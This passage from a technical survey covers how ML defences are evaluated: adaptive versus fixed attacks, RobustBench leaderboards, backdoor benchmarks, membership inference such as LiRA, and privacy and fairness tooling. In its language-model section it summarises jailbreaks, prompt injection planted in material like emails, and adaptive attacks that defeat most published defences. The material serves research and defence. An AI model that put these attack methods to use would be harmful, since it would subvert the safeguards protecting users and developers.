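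These are adaptive attacks, in which the attacker redesigns the attack using knowledge of the defence. After 2018 more developers tried them on their own defences, with limited success. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 recent defences they tested, even though the developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. Developers have an incentive to stop testing once the first few attacks fail, so it matters who runs the attacks as well as how they run them.

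### From attack libraries to benchmarks

CleverHans and Foolbox, two early software libraries, provide ready-made evasion attacks, so researchers don't have to write their own. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also includes poisoning and some privacy attacks, and Waheed and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive of the security libraries. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, ART's first major release added support for conventional models and for tabular data, which businesses use more than images.

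ART is still widely used. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a download statistics page saved in June 2026, shows about 28,000 downloads in a month, including automated ones, and lists version 1.20.1 of July 2025 as the latest. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical vulnerability in versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files without restricting their contents, which a malicious file could exploit, so evaluators should be careful with model files from strangers.

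A library leaves the choice of attack and settings to its user, so two published figures for "PGD" may come from attacks of very different strength. DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark, ran many combinations of attacks and defences on one platform. Croce and colleagues relay criticisms that it tested some defences under threat models they were not trained for and used excessively large perturbations. With a budget of half the brightness scale, for example, an attacker can turn any photograph into uniform grey, which no classifier could identify.

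The third criticism is that DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images. The average robust accuracy is 50%. But if each attack fools the model on a different 50 images, someone who tries both succeeds on all 100, and the worst-case robust accuracy is zero.

Comparing backdoor defences requires a new poisoned model for each setting. TrojanZoo is a library devoted mainly to backdoor attacks. BackdoorBench, first published in 2022, tested each of 9 defences against each of 8 attacks on several datasets and network types, with different shares of poisoned data. Testing every pair reveals defences that work against only one style of trigger. However, all the attacks existed before the defences were tested, and none was adapted to the defence it faced.

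### AutoAttack and RobustBench

RobustBench is the main attempt at a standard comparison for evasion. Croce and colleagues score every submitted model with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the ordinary training loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant can make the ordinary gradient vanish, but it leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradient, so gradient masking does not stop it directly.

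AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four. The RobustBench documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, gives an example with 50 images. A model scored 58% under a plain PGD attack, 54% under AutoAttack's first attack and 52% after the second. Each image accounts for two percentage points in this small sample, and the same model scored 59.53% on the full test.

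RobustBench excludes three types of defence: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that can give different outputs for the same input, and models that solve an optimization problem while classifying. These defences tend to defeat standard attacks without adding robustness. Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the model with the organisers, who rerun the evaluation. Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may exclude a good defence in exchange for reliable figures.

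AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules. In one such defence, k-winners-take-all, each layer passes on only its strongest signals, so the output jumps abruptly as the input changes. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and much of the drop came from Square Attack. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were misleading, ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and got 7.40%. An adaptive attack on another model with the same defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points.

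The best results on the main leaderboards are as follows:

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 73.71% | 93.68% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in Euclidean distance | 84.97% | 95.54% | About August 2025 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 42.66% | 75.22% | April 2026 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 59.68% | 78.62% | About August 2025 |

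On the first of these leaderboards, Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04%, within two points of their own measurement. The best entry from 2021 scores 66.56%. Almost all the newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 or earlier, and the project's code last changed around March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, so there may be stronger defences that nobody has submitted.

The ranking compares whole training recipes, so it is a poor guide to which defensive idea is best. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual training data. One method appears twice in the top ten. It scored 70.69% with a large network and 50 million synthetic images, and 67.31% with a smaller network and 20 million. That three-point gap is larger than most gaps between neighbouring methods.

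The leaderboard also gives the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model, and these corrections can change the models' ranking. MeanSparse is an operation that developers add to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. A neural ODE block processes features by solving a differential equation. The figures below come from RobustBench's leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

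| Addition | Dataset | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adaptive or transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse (second model) | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition appears to help under AutoAttack, but the later attack puts the modified model below the original. For MeanSparse, the attackers used a smooth approximation of the new operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done for other defences. For the neural ODE block, reusing altered images crafted on the original model was enough. Some of the differences are small (0.4 points is about 40 images in 10,000), and the true robustness of all these models may be lower still. But an evaluator using only AutoAttack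 would have ranked MeanSparse first on both datasets. AutoAttack's warning didn't help either, since the CIFAR-100 leaderboard does not mark the MeanSparse evaluation as unreliable.

Even a perfect attack would measure robustness to only one type of change. In the documentation's example, a standard model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three robust models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across a wider set of corruptions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images. This is a fair point about deployments that screen their inputs. However, AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool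 both it and the classifier, so a detector needs an adaptive test like any other defence.

### Language-model defences

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of malicious prompts that worked against earlier models, or run a generic automated attack with little computing power.

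In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each. The defences included special instructions in the prompt and further training on known attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the approach they thought most likely to work from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two prompt-based defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

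Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test procedure where they could. These procedures differ, so the success rates do not rank the 12 defences. The rates also do not show how much harder a defence makes an attack, because the researchers assumed ample computing power and did not try to measure the resources needed to break each defence. They argue that a defence should not count as security if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware. A company that wants to deter casual misuse might still value a defence that multiplies the resources an attacker needs, but it would have to measure those resources separately.

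Language models also lack a counterpart to AutoAttack. On images, gradient methods that need little compute beat human attackers, which made a strong automatic test possible. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable on text, where skilled people still often do better than automated attacks. A fixed suite for language models would therefore start with weaker automated attacks than RobustBench did.

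### The case for fixed attacks

A fixed suite tests every defence in the same way, and anyone can rerun it. Adaptive evaluation, according to RobustBench's documentation, takes a lot of time and is by definition not standardised. Two research groups will design different adaptive attacks for the same defence, and the more skilled group will report a lower robust accuracy. If a different group tests each defence, the ranking partly reflects the groups' skill. RobustML, an earlier project, relied on volunteers to test published defences, but Croce and colleagues found that it received too few evaluations to give an overview of the field.

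The leaderboard partly supports this view. For 16 of the top 20 CIFAR-10 entries, the best known attack lowers the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack by less than 0.1 points. The other four all add a component to an existing model or combine several networks. So AutoAttack seems dependable for ordinary adversarial training and less so for unusual designs. But the two accuracy figures also match when nobody has tried a better attack, which may be the case for some of the 16.

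Testing every defence with the same attack does not guarantee a fair comparison. An attack can measure one model's robustness accurately but overestimate another's by 11 points, as AutoAttack did with k-winners-take-all, and the overestimated defence then ranks too high. Over time, developers may also select designs that happen to pass the standard test. Reproducing results also depends on software maintenance. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* reports that this version of ART dropped support for TensorFlow v1, an old framework, so evaluations that use TensorFlow v1 need an older version of the library.

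The fixed suite is most useful for finding failures. A defence that fails a standard attack is broken, and the evaluator can discover this with little effort. Two CIFAR-10 models from papers at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 have a robust accuracy below 0.3% under AutoAttack, so nobody needs to design an adaptive attack for them. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defence works, but few enough defences pass that designing adaptive attacks for them is worth the effort. RobustBench works roughly this way. It uses AutoAttack as the entry test and corrects its results using outside attacks, although it cannot ensure that anyone attempts them.

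### Consequences for measuring side effects

The same problem affects any study of how a defence affects risks it was not built for. Nasr and colleagues list membership inference, poisoning and backdoors among the areas where later attacks broke published defences. Side-effect studies are even more prone to this problem, because their attacks usually come from work on undefended models and were not designed for the defence being tested.

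A simple membership inference attack labels a record as a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. On an undefended model, an attack with a threshold of 0.1 might correctly identify 80% of members and wrongly label 40% of non-members as members, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. If adversarial training then raises the loss on every record by 0.5, no record falls below the threshold, so the attack labels every record a non-member and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%. The privacy risk remains despite this drop, because members still have lower losses than non-members, and an attacker who raises the threshold to 0.6 restores the balanced accuracy to 70%.

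Croce and colleagues' own privacy test shows how hard such results are to interpret. They ran membership inference on the robust models in their collection, using each model's confidence on altered images. Some models leaked less than a standard one, and leakage followed the generalization gap much more closely than it followed robust accuracy. But an attacker who simply calls every correctly classified record a member already achieves

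$$\mathrm{Acc}_{bal}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1+A_{train}-A_{test}\big)$$

where A_train and A_test are the model's accuracies on training and test data. With accuracies of 99% and 80%, this is 59.5%. The confidence-based attack did little better than this simple rule, so the close link to the generalization gap may partly be a property of the attack. A stronger one, such as LiRA, might rank the models differently.

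An evaluator can reduce the problem by retuning the attack for each defended model and checking that it outperforms simple rules like this one. When retuning is impractical, the evaluator has to use an attack tuned to the undefended model, and that attack is probably weaker than it could be against the defended one. If measured leakage still rises after the defence, the increase is likely to be real and may be larger than measured. If it falls, the defence may have reduced the risk or only made this attack less effective.

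## Tools that measure privacy and fairness

Most privacy tools focus on membership inference, which Aerni and colleagues call the most general form of data leakage. The loss-threshold attack works badly because it uses the same threshold for every record, and a model has a low loss on an easy photograph whether or not that photograph was in its training data.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to judge each record against its own baseline. The attack has five steps:

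1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data and trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target. Half of them train on the record in question (the IN models) and half do not (the OUT models).
2. The attacker gives the record to every shadow model, notes the confidence p in the correct label, and converts it to φ(p) = log(p/(1−p)). This conversion stretches out values near 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a bell curve.
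3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the IN values and another to the OUT values.
4. The attacker gives the record to the target model and computes how much better the IN distribution explains the result than the OUT distribution does:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p\big(\phi_{obs}\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{in},\sigma^2_{in})\big)}{p\big(\phi_{obs}\mid\mathcal N(\mu_{out},\sigma^2_{out})\big)}$$

5. If Λ exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

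Suppose the target model is 99% confident about a photograph, so φ is about 4.6. If the IN models average 5 and the OUT models average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, Λ is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. If the OUT models instead average 4.8 because the photograph is easier, the same 99% confidence gives a Λ of about 0.94, which is almost no evidence either way. An attack with a single loss threshold would treat the two photographs identically.

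By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more members than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces a whole model to one confidence value and assumes normal distributions, but it still does much better than the loss-threshold attack, which finds no members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, using a separate threshold for each record gives a true positive rate of 1.7%, adding the conversion and the normal distributions raises it to 5.6%, and querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each image raises it to 8.4%.

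Training the shadow models takes most of the computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets. Each CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes, so training all 256 one after another would take roughly 26 hours. Each shadow model trains on a random half of the data, so the same 256 models can be used to test every record in the dataset. Using more than 64 models brings little benefit. With fewer than 64, it's better to estimate one variance for all records than a separate one for each.

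This is the online version of LiRA, and it requires new IN models for each new record the attacker targets. The offline version uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It calculates the probability that a non-member would receive a confidence as high as the one observed, which is about 0.5% for the first photograph above. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version's true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the online version's. Jebreel and colleagues found a much larger drop on their own CIFAR-10 models, from 10.3% online to 3.3% offline, so an evaluator who chooses the offline version may miss most of the leakage.

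LiRA can still work when some guesses about the target model are wrong. For one network, using shadow models of a slightly different design lowered the attack's true positive rate from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong data augmentation (the random shifts and flips applied to training images) weakened the attack more.

Jebreel and colleagues also tested LiRA on models trained with more care to avoid overfitting. They added more varied image augmentation, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and stronger penalties on large parameters. In a further test, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they report:

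| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| With these measures and a pretrained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Leakage fell by a factor of 20 while accuracy rose. However, the pretrained network also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not account for all of the improvement in the last step. The test covers only the CIFAR-10 images, and information about the ImageNet images used for pretraining could leak too.

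A developer might use LiRA to find the most exposed records and protect them, but one run is a poor basis for this. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the attack 12 times, changing only the random seeds, with a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%. Together, the runs flagged 4,833 different images, but only 367 were flagged in all 12. When they instead ranked the images by likelihood ratio and took the top 2.24% from each run, a similar number, 368, appeared in all 12, but only 2,280 appeared at least once. A developer should therefore prefer rankings to yes-or-no verdicts, and combine several runs.

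### ML-Doctor and ML Privacy Meter

The ML Privacy Meter library measures only membership inference. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most privacy analysis of production models relied on libraries of this kind, so an outdated attack in such a library could make many deployed models look safer than they were.

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran four kinds of attack on the same models: membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference and model extraction. They trained 20 models, using five network designs on each of four image datasets. The datasets contain faces (CelebA and UTKFace), small greyscale pictures of clothing (FMNIST), and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (STL10). The attacker could have full access to the model or only query it, and could hold part of the training data, similar data or no data.

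Membership inference worked best on the models that overfitted most. All 20 models reached 100% accuracy on their training data, but test accuracy was around 90% on FMNIST and 52% to 59% on STL10. For the smallest network, membership inference was 58% accurate on FMNIST and 82% on STL10. Model extraction worked less well on models that overfitted more. Copies of another network, ResNet18, had a fidelity of 93% on FMNIST and 52% on STL10. Liu and colleagues explain that an overfitted model depends heavily on its exact training records, which the attacker doesn't have.

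Across the models, the success rates of membership inference and model extraction had a correlation of −0.82. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 models share four datasets, which differ in much more than how easily a model overfits them. Liu and colleagues ranked the datasets' complexity by judgement, from plain grey images of clothing up to the varied photographs in STL10. They got better evidence by following models during training on the two face datasets. Between 10 and 100 passes through the data, membership inference became more successful and extraction less successful, even though the dataset stayed the same.

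A developer who reduces overfitting to protect against membership inference may make the model easier to steal. Data reconstruction also tended to work better on less overfitted models, except on FMNIST, while attribute inference had no clear relationship with overfitting. Overfitting is only a rough guide to membership risk. Carlini and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable to LiRA as the other.

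Liu and colleagues then tested two defences. DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of membership inference on CelebA from 72% to 50%, the level of random guessing. But it raised the fidelity of stolen CelebA models from 80% to 90%, and barely changed attribute inference. On STL10, it lowered test accuracy from 52% to 35% or less, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that DP-SGD generally preserves utility. The second defence, knowledge distillation, trains a smaller network on the original network's outputs and the true labels. It reduced test accuracy only slightly but gave less protection. On STL10, it lowered the accuracy of one membership inference attack from 68% to 62%.

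### Comparing private training methods

Opacus is a library for training PyTorch models with DP-SGD. The developer sets the clipping threshold, the noise level and δ, and the library calculates the total privacy budget. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used it in *DPMLBench* to build several of the twelve private training methods they compared, including plain DP-SGD. They tested them on four image datasets and four network designs, with privacy budgets from 0.2 to 1,000.

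Some methods change DP-SGD, for example by varying the noise during training or by compressing the gradients so that they need less noise. Others generate synthetic training data privately. A third approach, PATE, trains a "teacher" model on each part of the private data, adds noise to the teachers' votes on the labels of public images, and trains a "student" model on those images with the resulting labels.

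The best method depends on the network. With a privacy budget of 1 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, plain DP-SGD reduced the largest network's accuracy to about 11%, close to random guessing. RGP, a method that replaces each large parameter matrix with two thin ones, kept the same network above 90%. But on a much smaller network with a budget of 4, RGP reached only about two-thirds accuracy, compared with about 94% for plain DP-SGD. Wei and colleagues suspect that the compression discards useful information, and that this loss outweighs the benefit when there is less noise to avoid.

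To compare privacy, Wei and colleagues divide a private model's excess AUC by that of an ordinary model:

$$\text{privacy leakage}=\frac{\max(\mathrm{AUC}_{private},0.5)-0.5}{\max(\mathrm{AUC}_{ordinary},0.5)-0.5}$$

If an ordinary model has an AUC of 0.78 and a private one 0.57, a quarter of the leakage remains, because the AUCs are 0.28 and 0.07 above the chance level of 0.5. This ratio is unreliable when the ordinary model hardly leaks. On MNIST, the ordinary models' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, so a change of 0.01 could move the ratio by 50 percentage points or more.

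Wei and colleagues found that clipping contributed much of the protection, and that synthetic data and ensemble methods such as PATE resisted membership inference best. This resistance has to be weighed against accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest network trained with PATE was only about as accurate as guessing, even with a privacy budget of 1,000, so it had learned little that an attack could reveal. They also found that label differential privacy, which protects only each record's label, preserved more accuracy but resisted membership inference less well.

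### Proven limits and measured leakage

A privacy budget limits every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let D be a dataset that contains a record x, and D′ the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of trained models for which the attacker would call x a member. The true positive rate is then the probability that training on D gives a model in S, and the false positive rate is the probability that training on D′ does. Substituting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

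$$\mathrm{TPR}=\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta\;=\;e^{\varepsilon_{dp}}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

Neglecting δ, the highest true positive rates that this formula allows are as follows:

| False positive rate | ε_dp = 1 | ε_dp = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | No limit (2,981%) |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | No limit (298%) |
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 3.0% |

The guarantee is strong throughout at a budget of 1, but at a budget of 8 the formula places no limit on the true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1%. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, but the resulting second limit still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%. Even the 3.0% limit in the bottom row is weak protection, because LiRA achieved a true positive rate of only 2.2% at the same false positive rate against Carlini and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model.

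The size of the budget also depends on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. All twelve of Wei and colleagues' methods count two datasets as neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. If neighbours differ by replacing one record instead, the guaranteed budget can double, for example from 4 to 8.

Measured leakage is often far below the proven limit. One of Liu and colleagues' CelebA models had a privacy budget of 5.1, which allows attacks a balanced accuracy of up to 99.4%, but their attacks did no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues found that very small amounts of noise reduced the LiRA attack to chance, although the proven budget was still very large. In one setting, this noise lowered the model's accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.1%.

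The proof has to cover the worst possible dataset and attacker, so it may greatly overstate the risk to an ordinary photograph. Requiring a small privacy budget can also make a model too inaccurate to use. A measurement covers only the attacks and records that someone tested, and a stronger attack could overturn it. A failed attack is therefore useful evidence about present risk, but a developer can't use it to promise patients future privacy.

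### Auditing a privacy claim

A proof also protects nobody if the software doesn't implement it correctly. A programmer might, for example, clip the average gradient instead of each record's gradient, so that one record can have far more influence than the calculation assumes. Privacy auditing looks for violations of the claimed budget by running an attack and rearranging the limit above:

$$\varepsilon_{dp}\;\ge\;\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right)$$

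Suppose a developer claims a privacy budget of 1 with a negligible δ. If an attack has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 1%, the real budget is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, so the claim is false. If the true positive rate is only 2% at the same false positive rate, the lower bound is ln 2, or about 0.7, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

Auditors insert canaries or poisoned records into the training data to make violations easier to find. This strengthens the test, but a model already in use would have to be retrained, which is expensive.

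Large budgets are especially hard to audit. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models without a canary and the attack never wrongly reports it. The true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), so even if the attack never misses the canary, the auditor can conclude only that the budget is at least about 5.8. The auditor would need about 9,000 such models to disprove a claimed budget of 8 this way.

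The 2026 results from Jebreel and colleagues show that a model can pass an audit without having a differential privacy guarantee. Applying the formula to the three true positive rates in their CIFAR-10 table gives estimated minimum budgets of 4.6, 3.3 and 1.7. None of these models was trained with differential privacy, so none has a proven finite budget. If a developer falsely claimed a budget of 2 for the third model, this test would not detect it, because 1.7 is below 2. Testing at a false positive rate of 0.001% would not help on a single model, because with about 25,000 non-members that rate amounts to a quarter of one false positive, which is too few to measure.

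### AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn

AI Fairness 360, originally from IBM, and Fairlearn, originally from Microsoft, are libraries for measuring and reducing differences in how a model treats groups. Both libraries compute demographic parity and equalized odds, and offer mitigations that act before, during or after training. Waheed and colleagues consider Fairlearn the most comprehensive of the fairness libraries they surveyed.

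AI Fairness 360 includes reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts. A record from group a with outcome y gets the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{\Pr(a)\,\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a,y)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 500 borrowers from each of two groups, and 300 in the first group and 200 in the second repaid their loans. Repayers in the first group get a weight of 0.83 and those in the second get 1.25, so each group counts as having 250 repayers. The model then trains on data where group and repayment are unrelated, though its predictions may still differ between groups.

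AI Fairness 360 includes the adversarial approach of Zhang and colleagues, which acts during training. Fairlearn also has a training method, which repeatedly retrains an ordinary model with adjusted weights until it roughly meets a chosen fairness constraint. Both libraries can also adjust a finished model's decisions separately for each group, for example by lowering the loan approval threshold for one group. This avoids retraining, but the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision, which may be impractical or illegal.

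To compare mitigations, a developer can run each at several strengths and plot accuracy against disparity. The developer can then discard any version that has both lower accuracy and higher disparity than another. Among the remaining versions, higher accuracy comes with higher disparity, so the developer has to decide how to balance the two.

A common objection is that the resulting ranking depends on the metric, the dataset and how the data is split. The metric clearly matters, since the lender that became stricter looked fairer by the demographic parity gap but less fair by the p%-rule.

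Changing the dataset can have a similar effect. The lender with perfect foresight, whose two groups have repayment rates of 50% and 30%, would make the wrong decision about at least 10% of applicants if it had to approve both groups at the same rate (assuming groups of equal size). If both groups repaid at the same rate, the lender could follow this rule without making any wrong decisions. A method that enforces demographic parity could therefore appear to reduce accuracy a lot on the first dataset but not at all on the second.

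How the data is split affects the measured gap most when one group is small. If a test set has 800 applicants from one group and 200 from the other, with approval rates of 45% and 40%, the measured gap of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4. Another random split could easily show no gap, or one twice as large. Testing two methods on the same applicants cancels some of this error, but a difference of a point or two between them is weak evidence without repeated splits.

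These examples show how rankings could change, but not how often they do in practice. DPMLBench measured such a change among private training methods, with RGP performing far better than plain DP-SGD on one network and far worse on another. Developers choosing a fairness method should therefore compare the candidates on their own model and several splits of their own data, using a metric chosen beforehand.

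## Side effects found in studies of single pairs

Much of the evidence on side effects comes from studies that measured how one defence affected one risk it was not designed to reduce. In three early studies the defence exposed training records, and in two it made accuracy more uneven between classes or groups of people.

### Defences that expose training records

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference on image classifiers with and without adversarial training. One attack called an image a member if the model's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. A second attack altered the image with PGD first and then applied a threshold to the confidence on the altered version. Song and colleagues picked the thresholds that worked best, so the results describe a worst case. For CIFAR-10,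 with a large network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they report:

| Measurement | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on test images | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on altered training images | 0% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy on altered test images | 0% | 46.6% |
| Membership inference, unaltered images | 57.4% | 74.9% |
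| Membership inference, altered images | 50.9% | 75.7% |

With adversarial training, the best membership inference attack went from 7 percentage points above random guessing to 26. The drop in test accuracy explains little of this increase. An attacker who labels every correctly classified image a member is right only 56.4% of the time on the adversarially trained model. The same rule is right 74.7% of the time on adversarially altered images, because the model is much less robust on new images than on those it trained on.

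The leakage also grew with the strength of the defence. The best attack was 66.5% accurate at a training budget of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. It was 67.2% accurate when only half of the training images were altered. This steady rise is hard to explain by an unrelated difference between the two models.

But the effect isn't universal. Song and colleagues also tested three defences that train on a provable upper bound on the loss. On the FMNIST clothing pictures, the best attack on these models was at most 52.7% accurate, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary model. All three models got fewer than 90% of their training images right, so they had learned less that could leak about those images. On face photographs, where the models fitted their training data closely, one of these defences raised the attack's accuracy from 55.9% to 76.1%. The attack figures are balanced accuracies,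 which can hide a leak that affects only a few people.

Group fairness can expose records too, but it affects far fewer people. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) used Fairlearn's training method to enforce equalized odds on decision trees, which classify a record through a series of simple questions. One dataset covered 16,672 law students, divided into four subgroups by race and outcome. The attack used a separate loss threshold for each subgroup. Enforcing equalized odds raised the attack's success from 71.1% to 81.8% on the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, and from 51.0% to 51.5% on the largest subgroup, which contained four-fifths of the students.

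Chang and Shokri call the subgroup with the lowest accuracy "unprivileged". This term can mislead because, in the law data, that subgroup is 2.7% of the students and belongs to the larger racial group. For students in the smaller racial group with the same outcome, the attack improved only from 72.6% to 74.5%.

The model's accuracy on the exposed students' subgroup barely improved on test data, rising from 10.8% to 11.8%, although it rose from 43.4% to 54.3% on training data. Chang and Shokri attribute the leakage to memorization of such small subgroups. On artificial data, Fairlearn's method raised the attack's success on the worst-served subgroup from 63.9% to 68.8%, while enforcing fairness by adjusting the finished model's outputs lowered it to 55.0%. However, that adjustment equalized the error rates mainly by cutting another subgroup's training accuracy from 85.6% to 48.4%.

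The fairness constraint itself may not have caused all the extra leakage. When Chang and Shokri divided the same students by gender, the ordinary tree's training gap was 3.5 percentage points, so a constraint allowing a gap of 10 points should have changed nothing. But training accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.6% under Fairlearn's method. The method evidently also changes the model in some other way, and a closer fit to the training data may account for part of the leakage.

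Unlike both of these defences, explanations leave the model unchanged and only release more information about it. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that use gradients to score each attribute's influence on a prediction. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Small changes to those records then hardly affect the prediction, so the scores for their attributes are all close to zero. The attack therefore classifies a record as training data if the variance of its scores is below a threshold.

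This attack beat guessing on two datasets with many yes-or-no attributes, one about shoppers (600 attributes) and one about hospital stays in Texas (6,170). It failed on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, census records and records of diabetic patients. The census and diabetes models had almost no gap between training and test accuracy, which would explain those two failures. But the CIFAR-100 model was 97% accurate on training images and 29% on test images, so a large gap was not enough for the attack to succeed. Shokri and colleagues found that the variance differed too much between images to separate members from non-members.

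Shokri and colleagues also found no sign that explanations help an attacker who already knows the model's loss on a record. Membership leakage from explanations therefore matters most when a service returns only a label and an explanation. The amount of leakage also depends on the type of explanation. When the explanation averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, the attacker did no better than guessing, though such averages may describe the model less faithfully. Explanations that list influential training records leak far more, because a training record often appears in the explanation of its own prediction. On data with many attributes, Shokri and colleagues could use these explanations to recover almost the whole training set. *DeepLeak* (2026) is an example of continuing work on reducing membership leakage from explanations.

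### Defences that make accuracy less equal

Adversarial training lowers average accuracy, and some classes lose much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with and without it, at a budget of 8/255. They list the two classes with the highest error in ordinary training and the two with the lowest:

| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
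|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The gap between the error rates for cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Both error rates roughly tripled, so the ratio between them fell only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. The wider gap may therefore just be a result of the model getting worse overall.

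Xu and colleagues raise this question and answer it with a simplified mathematical model, in which one class is more spread out than the other and so harder to classify. As a one-dimensional example, suppose one class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best single cut-off between them is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. If an attacker can shift any point by 0.5, the cut-off with the fewest errors under attack is −0.08. With that cut-off, the error rates on unaltered data are 2.8% and 14.9%. The average error barely changes, from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 to 12 percentage points.

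So adversarial training can widen a gap between classes without making the model much worse on average. But the simplified model also predicts that the easier class improves, whereas on CIFAR-10 all four listed classes got worse, so it can't show how much of the measured gap arises this way. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another network, another dataset and other defences. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) describes several later attempts to close the gap as unsatisfactory.

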